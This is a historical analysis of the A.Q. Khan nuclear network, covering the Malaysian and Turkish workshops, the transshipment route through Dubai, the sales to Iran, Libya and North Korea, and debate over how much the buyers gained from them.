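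Tahir told SCOPE that the parts were for the oil and gas business in Dubai. The story was plausible because SCOPE belonged to an oil-services group, and Malaysian law did not require anyone to check it. In April 2002, on Tahir's recommendation, SCOPE hired Urs Tinner as a full-time technical consultant. He set up machine tools from Britain, France and Taiwan and recommended the Singapore subsidiary of Bikar, a German company, as the metal supplier. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium in grades that no export list covered.

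Tinner took back the drawings of each component as soon as SCOPE had finished making it, saying he was protecting trade secrets. He also erased the drawings from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took the hard disk and his own personnel file. The police thought he was covering his tracks. But according to the reports collected in Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006), he was also a CIA informant, so he may have been collecting evidence as well.

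SCOPE's paperwork traced its shipments only as far as Dubai. A packing list from August 2002 named Gulf Technical Industries, the Griffins' former or current firm there, as the recipient, but Tinner had the goods sent to an electrical equipment factory in the same city. Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent four shipments to another Dubai company, Aryash Trading. The police found no document showing that SCOPE had exported anything to Libya.

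The network repacked goods in Dubai and gave them a new destination. Albright and Hinderstein explain that goods moving through Dubai's free zone faced few meaningful checks, and that most of the items found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some more than once. A Malaysian customs officer would have seen an ordinary export to a trading company, and by the time the goods left for Libya, Malaysian authorities could no longer stop them. But whoever repacked the last consignment left the parts in wooden boxes bearing SCOPE's logo, which identified the manufacturer to the men who opened the containers in Italy.

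### Did SCOPE know?

The police cleared SCOPE, finding that its managers had believed the contract was legitimate and that the parts could have been meant for many other industries. Officers showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysia's nuclear licensing board, whose experts couldn't say what the parts were for without seeing more of the assembly. Albright and Hinderstein also thought SCOPE's owners seemed unaware.

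The Malaysian police were not well placed to find that the company knew what the parts were for. Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* (2004) reported that the prime minister promised an investigation "without fear or favour" into his son's company and, on the same occasion, called the parts "generic". Two weeks later the police agreed with him. The opposition leader Lim Kit Siang asked for an all-party inquiry, and American officials reportedly doubted the police account. Tahir reportedly said years later that Scomi's leaders had known where the parts were going, but he was suing them for 75 million ringgit. SCOPE's workers probably believed they were making oil and gas parts, but the evidence that its managers believed this is weaker.

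The police also argued that nobody in Malaysia had broken any law. They said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty controlled nuclear materials, not equipment, and that Malaysia had not signed the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that requires states to report exports of specialised nuclear equipment to the IAEA. The treaty's third article does cover equipment specially designed for producing fissile material. But the treaty binds governments, and Malaysia's atomic energy law did not apply it to companies making such parts, so the police were probably right that SCOPE had committed no offence.

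### Work split among three countries

The network chose workshops that had the materials and machines needed for a particular job. Albright and Hinderstein count about half a dozen important workshops. SCOPE made stationary aluminium parts, and workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and magnets using parts imported from Europe and elsewhere. Tradefin built the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the cascades and draws it off. It also tried to make steel rotors for the P-2 centrifuge but failed.

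Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear exports, and it had hardly any export controls of its own. South Africa and Turkey did belong, which helped the network because members trusted one another, and companies in those two countries could import from other members with almost no checks on the final use. Neither government enforced its own rules adequately. According to Fitzpatrick, two people in the network who were based in South Africa obtained German equipment for Pakistan by altering old order forms from an innocent company.

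Because the work was split up, most people did not know what it was for. Breivik and Toft think that probably only a few people in each workshop knew the real purpose, and that Bikar, which sold the aluminium, most likely did not. People who machined simple metal parts could easily remain unaware, but this was much harder at Tradefin, where engineers had to design a system for uranium gas. Meyer admitted to prosecutors that he had known the equipment was for an enrichment plant. After Libya renounced its programme, he and Wisser exchanged two text messages that read "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all" and "They fed us to the dogs."

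*Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006) discusses interviews in which Geiges told the journalist Steve Coll why he had not reported the contract. Geiges was three years from retirement, and "rocking the boat at that stage was simply not an option". He worried that he would make a fool of himself if he reported the contract and it turned out to be legal, and that no other employer would hire him afterwards. Two years into the work he realised that the customers must be in the Middle East. He reassured himself by calculating that the plant would make just under 24 kilograms of material a year, about enough for one bomb, so the buyer would need two centuries to catch up with Israel. Libya had ordered enough centrifuges for ten bombs a year. Geiges may have been thinking only of the part of the plant he was working on, but if he meant the whole plant, he underestimated its output by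 a factor of ten even though he had guessed the region and the purpose.

Perkovich concludes that greed was the main motive and that the suppliers used the unfairness of the nuclear order to excuse it. Griffin told Coll that the world would be safer if everybody had "a big stick". Many industrialists who sold to Pakistan had the simpler excuse that if they refused an order, others would fill it, according to the London institute's study, quoted by The Rag Blog.

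### Why leaving Pakistan helped and hurt

Moving production abroad let Khan sell more than KRL had in its stores and keep selling after he lost control of the laboratory in March 2001. His workshops did not need Pakistani money or permission. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said in 2006 that the agency had found 30 companies in 30 countries involved in the network.

Khan gave up a good deal of protection by relying on workshops abroad. While he ran KRL, he could use cargo planes, and customs officers did not inspect what he sent or received. Foreign governments could complain about a Pakistani flight, but they could hardly search it. Parts from Malaysia had to go by sea on a commercial ship, whose German owner could order it into an Italian port. The workshops kept delivery notes and employed people who owed Khan nothing, in countries where the police could question them.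 Each new supplier was also one more person whom an intelligence service might recruit, and Urs Tinner had free access to the Malaysian factory.

Splitting the work among suppliers limited the damage to the network when searchers at Taranto took the Malaysian parts off the BBC China. They missed a consignment of Turkish parts, which sailed on to Libya. Tahir said that two weeks after the seizure he sent electrical equipment from another Turkish supplier, Selim Alguadis, to Libya through Dubai, and that nobody stopped it.

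### The "nuclear Wal-Mart"

ElBaradei compared the network to Wal-Mart. The Heritage Foundation applied the comparison to Pakistan itself, and American congressmen used it in the title of a hearing, *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart* (2007). In *Understanding the Nature of the A.Q. Khan Network*, Tertrais (2007) objects that the comparison leaves out where the network came from. He argues that most analysts had studied Pakistan's exports without relating them to its imports. He calls the network a "privatized subsidiary" of a larger state network, built to supply Pakistan's own programme, and suggests the term "imports-exports enterprise" instead.

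The comparison of the Khan network to Wal-Mart fits only in part. A shop sells to the public from stock, while the network had only a few customers, all of them governments. It had stock only until Pakistan's old P-1 centrifuges ran out, and those came from the country's import programme, as did most of the network's suppliers. Fitzpatrick rejects the comparison because the range of goods was narrow. The network is known to have supplied only centrifuge technology and, at least once, a weapon design. But Khan's salesmen did approach several governments without being asked, and Albright and Hinderstein write of "one-stop shopping" because a buyer could get nearly everything for enrichment from him.

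Tertrais's description fits the sales to Iran better than the later ones to Libya. SCOPE had never worked for Pakistan's programme, and by 2002 Khan no longer ran the laboratory that the network had grown out of. In the Libyan deal he acted more like a general contractor, taking on the whole project and hiring others to do the work. But the network never managed to make the P-2's rotors outside Pakistan, and Libya might have had to make them itself in Workshop 1001. RUSI's *The Khan network* therefore overstates the case when it calls the deal the first time that a private enterprise controlled all the elements of a nuclear weapons programme.

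## What was sold to Iran, Libya and North Korea

The missing rotors were the largest gap between what Khan's network promised and what it delivered, but there were others. Counting offers and orders would overstate the sales, because a transfer takes place only when something usable reaches the buyer.

Khan and his associates sold drawings, machines and parts, whole plants, and advice. Drawings are easy to copy, and the seller keeps a set, so nobody can be sure of recovering them all. Machines and parts leave the best evidence, because inspectors can count them and swab them for traces of uranium. A whole plant also needs pipework, power supplies and uranium gas, and a contract of that size leaves invoices and shipping papers. Advice leaves little beyond travel records and the memories of those present. The record is therefore strongest on hardware, and it probably understates what the buyers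 got on paper and by word of mouth.

| Sale | What reached the buyer | Price | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1987 | P-1 drawings, parts of one or two machines | About $3 million | Iran's papers, which the IAEA found consistent with its other information |
| Iran, 1994–96 | Parts for 500 P-1s, more P-1 drawings, P-2 drawings | About $3 million in cash | Shipping papers, and accounts from both buyers and sellers |
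| Libya, 1991 | P-1 drawings and some parts | Not public | Libya's own later account |
| Libya, 1997 | 20 P-1s and parts for 200 more | No separate figure | Equipment that inspectors examined |
| Libya, 2000–03 | Two P-2s, P-2 parts without rotors, a workshop, uranium gas, warhead documents | About $100 million agreed | Equipment, payment records and shipping papers |
| North Korea, after 1997 | One or two dozen P-1s and P-2s, drawings, a little uranium gas | Missiles, perhaps also cash | Statements by Pakistani officials and Khan |

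### Iran

The first approach to Iran seems to have come through Europeans. Pollack attributes it to employees of Leybold-Heraeus, Lerch's old company, in 1985. Tahir told the Royal Malaysia Police that a German engineer, Heinz Mebus, had taken part in talks about centrifuge designs in 1984 or 1985. This was hearsay, because by his own account Tahir became involved in Khan's foreign sales only about ten years later.

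The main document for the 1987 deal is one handwritten page, which Iranian officials showed to inspectors in January 2005. The IAEA's *Statement of the DDG-SG in the June 2005 Board of Governors' Meeting* (2005) describes it as having no dates, names, signatures or addresses. Iran did not hand over a copy until October 2007. Inspectors then accepted, from certain features of the page, that it dated from 1987, but they could not identify who wrote it.

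The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) describes an offer to Iran of a dismantled centrifuge with its drawings, plans for a "complete plant", materials for 2,000 centrifuges, workshop equipment, and the means to turn enriched uranium into metal and cast it. In theory, 2,000 P-1 centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for about one bomb a year, and casting the metal is a step towards making the bomb itself.

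Iran says it took only the drawings and some parts of one or two dismantled machines, and that it bought other items on the page from ordinary suppliers. It showed inspectors delivery papers for most of these items. It also produced a confidential letter of 28 February 1987 from the head of its atomic energy organisation to the prime minister, who endorsed it five days later. The purchase was therefore government policy, whatever the machines were meant for. The IAEA judged Iran's account of this deal consistent with its other information.

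In *A letter written by A.Q. Khan to his wife*, which he wrote for safekeeping in December 2003, Khan said that a general had asked him to give the Iranians "a set of drawings and some components", and that these had gone through a Dr Niazi, Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto's dentist and confidant. He wrote in the margin, "Must have got money for it ($1 million)." Pollack reads this as Khan admitting his own share, but the sentence has no subject and comes straight after Niazi's name, so Khan may have meant him. Khan also wrote that "we had no direct contact" with the Iranians. That may be true of KRL in 1987, but the letter omits the second deal.

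Iran said it then heard nothing from the network until 1993, when the sellers approached an Iranian company unconnected to the atomic energy organisation. Key members of the network gave inspectors a different account, and the IAEA could not confirm Iran's. The disagreement matters because Iran presumably had a plan for the centrifuges if it sought them out, but may still have been undecided if the sellers approached it first.

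Iran kept changing its dates for the second deal. Shipping papers it provided in 2005 put the first deliveries in January 1994, before the first meeting it had declared with the sellers. When inspectors pointed this out, Iran reported two earlier trips, in August and December 1993. Inspectors also wondered why the network had delivered much the same P-1 drawings twice. The first set may have been poor, since Khan passed off rejected drawings on his customers.

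Libya had ordered most of the goods that Iran received. It agreed to buy P-1 technology from Khan in 1991, but the UN imposed sanctions on it the following year, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told inspectors that they had seen and received some of that equipment. The IAEA concluded that between 1994 and 1996 the network delivered to Iran what it had failed to deliver to Libya.

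Tahir remembered the shipment differently, as two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan. Both accounts could be right if Khan had been filling Libya's order from KRL's surplus, or if the consignments mixed old machines with stored goods. Nobody can settle the question from the paperwork, because Iran told the IAEA that no detailed list of the containers' contents existed. If the containers held all 500 sets of parts that Iran acknowledges, the $3 million in cash that Tahir described comes to $6,000 a centrifuge. Libya later agreed to pay roughly $10,000 for each P-2, a price that included the rest of the plant.

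There is physical evidence for where the machines came from. Inspectors had found particles of enriched uranium on Iranian equipment, and Iran said the contamination came from its foreign suppliers. In 2005 the IAEA obtained centrifuge parts from Pakistan for comparison and tested a centrifuge that the network had supplied to another country. By February 2006 it judged that, on balance, the results supported Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched particles, but it could not yet explain the rest.

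In 1996, at a meeting in Dubai, the network gave Iran a full set of drawings for the P-2, Pakistan's better centrifuge, to make up for the poor quality of the P-1 parts. Key members of the network confirmed this. Copying the drawings was the network's only cost. Iran denied receiving any P-2 parts. The IAEA had information in 2006 that suggested otherwise, but could not substantiate it.

The sellers also gave advice. Citing Iranian information, Albright and Hinderstein (2006) report in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* that the sellers and Iran held 13 official meetings between 1994 and 1999, some of them on technical problems. Albright and Hinderstein could not establish whether the meetings continued after 1999.

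### Libya

Libya was the most open of Khan's customers, yet its first account left out more than ten years. In December 2003 Libyan officials dated their dealings with the network from 1995. Early in 2007 members of the network told the IAEA about older contacts, and Libya then corrected its timeline. Crail notes in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the omissions did not conceal any remaining weapons work. Because of them, however, accounts written before the IAEA published its chronology in September 2008 tend to start too late. Tahir, for instance, told the Malaysian police that Libya had first contacted Khan in 1997.

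In the corrected version, Khan met a senior Libyan official in January 1984, explained how a country could get nuclear material and offered to sell centrifuge technology. The official thought Libya lacked the trained people and industry it needed, and Libya declined the offer.

Other Libyan officials met Khan between late 1989 and January 1991 and agreed to buy P-1 technology. In January 1991 they received drawings and some components, but no complete machines, and in February they set up a committee to assess what they had bought. Libya told the IAEA that the deal went no further because Khan's information was not worth the price and because of the 1992 sanctions. Both could be true, but only the sanctions explain why goods that Libya had ordered were left in Dubai for Iran to collect.

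In July 1995 Libya decided to revive its programme and went back to the network for P-2 centrifuges, but it got P-1s instead, starting in 1997. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the network also supplied equipment for feeding in and drawing off the gas, and frequency converters to control the speed of the motors. They report that some of this equipment came from outside Pakistan.

Sources disagree about when Libya ordered the 10,000 P-2s. Pollack puts the agreement in 1997, and Albright and Hinderstein put the order in the late 1990s. The IAEA puts the order after two sample P-2s arrived in September 2000. The IAEA's date is the best of the three because inspectors had the payment and shipping papers. The earlier dates may reflect an understanding reached before the firm order, since Libya had been asking for P-2s from 1995.

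Albright and Hinderstein report that one of the two samples lacked the surface coating that protects the metal from the corrosive uranium gas, so Libya could not have used it for enrichment. The large order lacked rotating parts, including the steel rotor tubes and the bellows, the flexible joints that connect the tubes.

A plant also needs gas to enrich, and the network supplied very little. Libya had discussed buying 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride but received only about 2 tonnes, in three cylinders that arrived in September 2000 and February 2001. The gas is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so the delivery contained about 1.35 tonnes of uranium. If that was natural uranium, it was under a quarter of the nearly six tonnes that one implosion bomb requires by Holdren's figures. Even the 20 tonnes would have kept a plant of 10,000 P-2s running at full capacity for only about three months.

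Libya owned 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, which it had bought from Niger between 1978 and 1981. Albright and Hinderstein list the ability to convert this into uranium hexafluoride gas among the things the network had promised, but the IAEA found no sign that Libya ever had the means to do so.

Tahir told the police that Khan had said the uranium gas went to Libya by air from Pakistan. The IAEA traced the cylinders' route but could not confirm where the gas was made, because its impurities matched nothing in the available databases. Tahir also said Khan had told him that a batch of centrifuges, possibly P-1s, was flown from Pakistan in 2001 or 2002. The IAEA's chronology lists no such delivery in those years, so either Tahir had the date wrong or Khan told him something untrue.

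### The warhead documents

In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave Libya papers on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Libyan officials passed them to inspectors in December 2003, reportedly in two white plastic shopping bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. The papers, mostly in English, described an implosion weapon. Libya said it had done no work with them, and inspectors who visited its military workshops and research institutes found nothing to contradict this. The papers are now outside Libya under the IAEA's seal.

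The design was Chinese. Some of the papers contained Chinese text, according to declassified CIA talking points. Albright and Hinderstein write that the design was apparently for a warhead that China tested on a missile in 1966, and they think the papers confirm older reports of Chinese help to Pakistan in the early 1980s. Khan wrote in his letter that China had given Pakistan drawings of a weapon, 50 kilograms of enriched uranium and 15 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. In return, he wrote, Pakistan had helped build a centrifuge plant at Hanzhong, sending 135 planeloads of equipment. Khan had a strong motive to make his work sound like state business, but he dated the letter 10 December 2003, nine days before Libya's announcement, so he was not trying to explain away the Libyan papers. This makes his account of the Chinese drawings somewhat more believable.

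In its public report, the IAEA wrote that it had learned the "likely origin" and route of most of the information, partly from the Pakistani authorities, but it did not name the country of origin.

It is less clear whether other customers got the same papers. Iran had a 15-page document on turning uranium gas into metal and casting it for weapon parts. Iranian officials said the network had supplied it unasked. In early 2006 they could not say when it had arrived, but by late 2007 they said it had come with the P-1 drawings in 1987. The same document was part of the larger package the network sold to Libya, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Lays Out Iran Weapons Suspicions*. The claim that Iran also received information on a weapon design depends largely on the word of one member of the network, who spoke to the IAEA in 2007. Based on that account, the agency wrote in 2011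 that it was concerned Iran might have obtained more advanced information than Libya had.

The evidence for North Korea is even weaker. The CIA's talking points describe a transfer of Chinese weapons technology as likely, but this is an inference from Khan's relationship with North Korea and from what he sold Libya.

Inspectors worried most about copies. They found that some members of the network had weapons documents more up to date than the one in Iran. Much of the network's sensitive information was also in electronic form, and sealing Libya's papers did not secure those files.

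### North Korea

Inspectors have never had the access in North Korea that the IAEA had in Libya, and in 2006 Albright and Hinderstein noted that the agency was not actively investigating Khan's sales there. Most of the evidence about those sales comes from statements by people with something to hide.

Khan wrote to his wife that a Pakistani general had taken $3 million from the North Koreans through him and had asked him to give them "some drawings and machines". The general denies it. A Pakistani official told the Americans that Khan had signed a document admitting that he had transferred centrifuges, drawings, technical data and uranium hexafluoride. Pollack reports that Khan also told a senior general that he had supplied North Korea in the 1980s, but that the buyers could not use what they had bought. According to Fox News (2015), Khan said in 2008 that the purpose of one of his visits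 was to buy 200 shoulder-fired missiles.

Pakistan's official figures for the centrifuges Khan sent to North Korea have also varied. In September 2005 Musharraf said the number was "probably a dozen" (AFP, *Musharraf*, 2005). *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (Heinonen, 2020) gives two dozen P-1s and P-2s, supplied after 1997 with other equipment and small amounts of uranium hexafluoride, and cites Musharraf's memoirs for the transfer. Olli Heinonen ran the IAEA's investigation of the network, so his acceptance of the larger figure makes it somewhat more credible, though he too had to rely on what Pakistan disclosed.

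After Pakistan's government refused to let Western intelligence services question Khan, they received an account of the affair written by the ISI, Pakistan's main intelligence agency. Fox News' *New A.Q. Khan documents suggest Pakistan spread nuclear weapon technology* points out that the account contains nothing about North Korea or China. The ISI described its inquiry as a response to press reports and to disclosures by Iran and Libya, so Pakistan may have admitted in writing only what those two countries had already revealed.

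North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations, Song Ryol Han, said in 2009 that his country had never discussed uranium enrichment with Khan and had started a programme only after April of that year, according to a newspaper story reproduced in Starting Points (2009). Late in 2010 North Korea showed American visitors what appeared to be a working centrifuge plant, with machines that resembled the P-2. It could hardly have built such a plant from nothing in about a year and a half, so the ambassador's claim about when the programme started was almost certainly false. The machines' resemblance to the P-2 also makes it hard to believe that North Korea never discussed enrichment with Khan.

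Khan also released a letter that, if genuine, gives a date and a price for the sale. The National's *North Korea bribed Pakistani generals for nuclear bomb secrets, says top scientist* describes it as marked "Secret", dated 15 July 1998 and apparently signed by Jon Byong Ho, a secretary of the North Korean Workers' Party. The letter's writer said that one Pakistani military official had already received $3 million and that another had received half a million dollars and some jewellery. The officials concerned called it a fake, according to DW's *Nuclear conspiracy*. Simon Henderson, the British journalist who got the letter from Khan and wrote about it for the Washington Institute, said he could not authenticate it. Arms Control Wonk (2011) noted that it suited Khan well, since the writer blamed generals for the sale and congratulated Khan on Pakistan's nuclear tests.

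Khan's statements about North Korea are weak evidence on their own. Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011) examines one in which he repeated a North Korean claim that Russia had given the country 200 kilograms of plutonium in the mid-1950s. Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the site, calculated that this would have been about two-thirds of the plutonium the Soviet Union separated in 1955, and found no trace of such a gift in studies of the Soviet archives. The claim was convenient for Khan, because a country that already had the bomb could not have got it from him. The rest of his papers are harder for outsiders to check, because Henderson showed The Washington Post more documents than he gave Fox News to publish, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Where Are The Rest of Khan's Docs?* (2011).

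Khan and Musharraf both admitted that centrifuges went to North Korea. Their agreement is some evidence for the transfer, since they blamed each other for a great deal. The number of machines, the dates and the payment remain uncertain.

### Offers that came to nothing

Iraq is the best-documented case of a country that did not buy from Khan. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, UN inspectors found documents at Kamel's farm, including a one-page memo of 6 October 1990 from Iraq's intelligence service to its nuclear weapons programme. The memo summarised a meeting with an intermediary who claimed to represent Khan. The intermediary offered designs for a nuclear weapon, help with enriching uranium and making the bomb, and supplies from Western Europe through a company that Khan owned in Dubai. Khan himself could not meet the Iraqis so soon after their invasion of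 Kuwait, so the parties considered meeting an intermediary in Greece.

The Iraqi weapons scientists suspected a trap and asked for a sample. The Gulf War began three months after the memo, and the scientists told inspectors after 1995 that they had never received a sample. Pakistan and Khan denied making any offer, and the IAEA had not resolved the question when its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998.

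*Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2004) says only that the documents "may indicate" an approach by Khan, because an intermediary could have falsely claimed to speak for him. Later discoveries make it much more likely that Khan did approach Iraq. He was negotiating with Libya at the time, and the package offered to Iraq was close to the one Libya eventually bought, including the weapon design and the purchases through Dubai. An impostor could have described such a package in 1990 only with inside knowledge or by a remarkable guess.

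There is less evidence about the other approaches. Pollack reports that Khan visited Syria several times in the 1990s and seems to have proposed a weapons programme. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, denied any meetings but said he had rejected a written offer in early 2001. In the late 1980s Lerch's associates tried to interest South Africa, which already had its own centrifuge project. Albright and Hinderstein mention reports of an offer to Egypt. They also note that Khan travelled to Afghanistan between 1997 and 2003, which raised suspicions that he or his associates had offered help to al-Qaeda, but they cite no evidence of a deal there.

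### The fourth customer

The IAEA recovered or accounted for almost all the centrifuge parts and materials that came from Tahir's operation. But some records did not match anything that inspectors found in Libya, Dubai, Malaysia or the places in between. Heinonen told Pollack that members of the network spoke of "the fourth customer", and that investigators never learned whom they meant. Suspicion fell mostly on Middle Eastern countries that Khan had visited. Satellite photographs of Hasakah, Syria, showed a building that looked like the one planned for Libya's centrifuges, but it turned out to be a cotton-spinning factory.

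Pollack thinks India may have been another of Khan's customers. He argues that India is one of only three countries apart from Pakistan known to run centrifuges similar to Pakistan's, and that the other two, Iran and North Korea, were Khan's customers. India advertised in newspapers for centrifuge parts, and the specifications in its advertisements and tender papers almost match the G-2, the model for Khan's P-2. Wisser, who supplied both KRL and the Libyan project, also sold specialised equipment to India's centrifuge programme from the late 1980s, according to a South African court document. Pollack also sees a sign of a guilty conscience in the two contradictory explanations Khan gave his interrogators of how the technology could have reached India. One was that his foreign suppliers had served both countries without telling either, and the other was that somebody with Indian connections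 in the Dubai office had taken the drawings.

Khan hated India, but Pollack argues that he could still have sold to it, because he despised its enrichment work and knew it already had plutonium. Khan also excused his sales to North Korea by saying it already had plutonium. The Indian centrifuge differs slightly from the P-2 in ways that seem to make it more likely to fail, and Pollack suggests that Khan may have sabotaged the design. But the differences could also be mistakes that Indian engineers made while adapting it.

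The argument is weakest on whether Khan himself was involved. Pakistan got the G-2 design from Europe, and Pollack himself reports that Wisser tried to sell centrifuge designs to South Africa at about the time he began supplying India. Wisser or Lerch could have sold India the same designs without Khan's knowledge, which was Khan's first explanation. Khan's contradictory answers are also weaker evidence than Pollack thinks, because he would have given an interrogator some answer about India whether or not he was guilty. The answers come largely from Musharraf's memoir, and as Pakistan's president Musharraf had good reason to suggest that India had copied its centrifuge from Pakistan's.

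The dates also do not fit very well. India was experimenting with this faster type of centrifuge before 1992, but the missing shipments came from the operation that Tahir set up for Libya after 1997, so an Indian purchase in the late 1980s would not explain them.

The missing shipments may not have gone to a customer. Heinonen wondered whether somebody had destroyed or dumped them. The network had already sold Iran some goods that Libya had ordered, so its records could also include orders that it redirected or never filled. "The fourth customer" could have been a country that Khan's salesmen still hoped to sell to.

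## What the sales did for the buyers' weapons programmes

A state that has centrifuges can enrich uranium only once its own people can build or at least assemble the machines, run them in cascades for months and replace the ones that break. Khan's customers bought the machines but had to develop most of that ability themselves. Even a fourth customer that had received every missing shipment would have had no enriched uranium, only machines that might one day make some. Libya is the best test of the difference between having centrifuges and being able to enrich uranium, because it ordered the most and later let inspectors see nearly everything.

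### Libya's single machine

Libya had been trying to build a centrifuge since the early 1980s with the help of a foreign expert. When he left in 1992, his Libyan technicians still had no working machine. In 1986 Libya also bought a uranium conversion plant in modules from a Japanese company, but it assembled only part of the plant and never ran it.

Libya made slow progress even with the 20 assembled P-1s that began arriving in June 1997. According to the IAEA, Libya dated its first successful test of a single machine to October 2000. Technicians then began installing three small cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines, which together would have used fewer than half of the 220 P-1s Libya had received whole or in parts. In April 2002, before any of the cascades was complete, Libya moved the equipment elsewhere for security reasons. It told inspectors that it had used no uranium in any of the tests.

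Libya confirmed that its programme had aimed at weapons since the mid-1980s, but inspectors concluded that it could neither design nor make the components of a weapon.

American intelligence agencies had expected much more. In 1999 they estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon in 2015 at the earliest. Two years later they moved the date forward to 2007, assuming it would have foreign help. The commission that reviewed American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction after the Iraq war found in *Case Study: Libya* (2005) that analysts had known fairly accurately what Libya was receiving but had often "equated procurement activity with weapons system capability", which it called a fundamental error. They made this error partly because the agencies collected far more information about purchases than about anything else. The commission also thought that many technical analysts poorly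 understood the science and industry a country needs to turn parts into a weapon.

Before 1999 the same agencies had regarded Libya as an "inept bungler" because it had no high-technology industry and few trained scientists, and neither fact had changed by 2001. The Libyan official who turned Khan down in 1984 had given much the same reasons, and his judgment proved more accurate than the 2001 estimate.

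Those analysts gave only the earliest date by which Libya "could" have a weapon and did not say how likely that was. Libya also gave up in 2003, so nobody can know what it would have had by 2007. But Libya had needed three years to get one ready-made machine working, and it still lacked the rotors for the 10,000 P-2s. A 2004 estimate, written after inspectors had visited, accepted that 2007 had been unrealistic. The same problems make Albright and Hinderstein's four or five years for assembling the plant look optimistic. The commission suggested that the lack of progress may have been one of Gaddafi's reasons for abandoning the programme.

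### Tacit knowledge

Libya was short of tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot get from drawings or parts. Even a far richer country can fail without it. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in autumn 2025, the centrifuge specialist Scott Kemp said that Japan built a large enrichment plant in which almost all the machines eventually broke. Japan's engineers could make a working centrifuge, but they kept repeating a mistake that stopped it from lasting.

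The modern centrifuge first spread through the people who had developed it. Captured German and Austrian scientists worked on it with Soviet colleagues after the Second World War, and took their knowledge of the design home in 1956. By the end of 1957, American intelligence officers had interviewed one of them, West Germany had hired two, and Dutch designers had learned the basic ideas from another at a conference. The United States then hired one of the former prisoners, Gernot Zippe, to rebuild the machine, and published his reports on the work between 1958 and 1960.

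From then on anyone could read how a simple centrifuge worked. The argument over Iran is mainly about how much a beginner still had to learn from other people.

### Whether Iran needed Khan

Albright and Hinderstein think Iran probably could not have enriched uranium without the network. Similarly, the conference presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* describes Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as unable to make centrifuges on their own and turning to illicit purchases instead.

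Kemp argues in his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) that Iran, like Pakistan, had a centrifuge programme before it received any foreign help, and would almost certainly have succeeded without it. He thinks Khan's help may even have been a hindrance. Khan had taken the drawings of an advanced machine that was very hard to make, and they lacked key manufacturing details. Pakistan's engineers had to make so many compromises that they lost the performance that had made the design attractive. Iran and Libya then bought the same difficult design, again with incomplete help.

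The performance figures support him on the quality of the goods. Kemp's figure for the IR-1, Iran's version of the P-1, is as low as Holdren's, at 0.6 to 1 separative work unit a year. The German firm DEGUSSA had built a simple Soviet-type centrifuge in 1959 that produced about 0.9 units a year, and offered it for $235, or roughly $1,800 in 2012 money. If Iran's second deal came to $6,000 a centrifuge, Iran paid more than three times as much for parts that it then struggled to copy.

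Iran's timetable is consistent with the sales having helped its programme either a little or a lot. Arms Control Wonk notes that Iran admitted having trouble making components and said that it put no uranium gas into a P-1 centrifuge until 1999, twelve years after its first purchase. A country that had simply bought a capability would not have needed that long. But Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* describes the designs delivered in the late 1980s as incomplete and those of the mid-1990s as fuller. Iran therefore first used gas in a P-1 within about five years of receiving better drawings and 500 sets of parts, roughly what one would expect if the second delivery had helped. The timing does not prove that it did, because Iran also moved its centrifuge work to a new workshop in 1995.

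Kemp concedes that buying from Khan may have won the buyers' programmes more money and political support at home. But he notes that Western intelligence services were watching Khan, a drawback the buyers had not foreseen. Khan's customers kept their secret for far less time than the Soviet Union, which opened a centrifuge plant in 1957 that the United States learned of only 34 years later, when Russia disclosed it.

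### Countries that did it alone

Kemp's main evidence is the record of other countries. Of the 20 that acquired centrifuges, he counts 14 that developed, without foreign assistance, a simple machine good enough for making weapons. On average they took 25 months, give or take 11, to reach a design ready for mass production. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge.

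The American and British teams never had more than 15 technical staff, and their tools were similar to those in a college workshop today. The British drove their first machines with hi-fi amplifiers and hired unskilled workers, whom Kemp calls "milkmen", to make parts for their pilot plant. Australia's programme, the slowest of the independent ones, never employed more than six people.

| Programme | Starting point | Milestone | Time taken |
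|---|---|---|---|
| Independent programmes, average | Start of research | Design ready for mass production | About 2 years |
| United States and Britain | Start of research, 1960 | Design ready for mass production | About 15 months |
| Australia | Start of research, 1965 | Working cascade | Almost 6 years |
| Iran | First purchase, 1987 | Uranium gas in a P-1, 1999 | 12 years |
| Iran | First purchase, 1987 | Reactor-grade uranium from a cascade of 164 machines, 2006 | 19 years |
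| Libya | First purchase, 1991 | One machine tested without uranium, 2000 | 9 years |
| North Korea | Purchases after 1997 | Plant shown to visitors, 2010 | At most 13 years |

The wide gap between the top and bottom of the table exaggerates Kemp's case, because a finished design is an earlier milestone than a running cascade. The fairest comparison with Iran is therefore Australia, which took six years to Iran's nineteen. Iran also suspended enrichment for about two years from late 2003 under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany.

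Two of Kemp's quickest examples, the American and British teams, also had the sort of help that he says a country can do without. Zippe had just spent two years rebuilding the Soviet machine in the United States, and Kemp himself reports that the Americans deliberately passed the technology to Britain in 1960.

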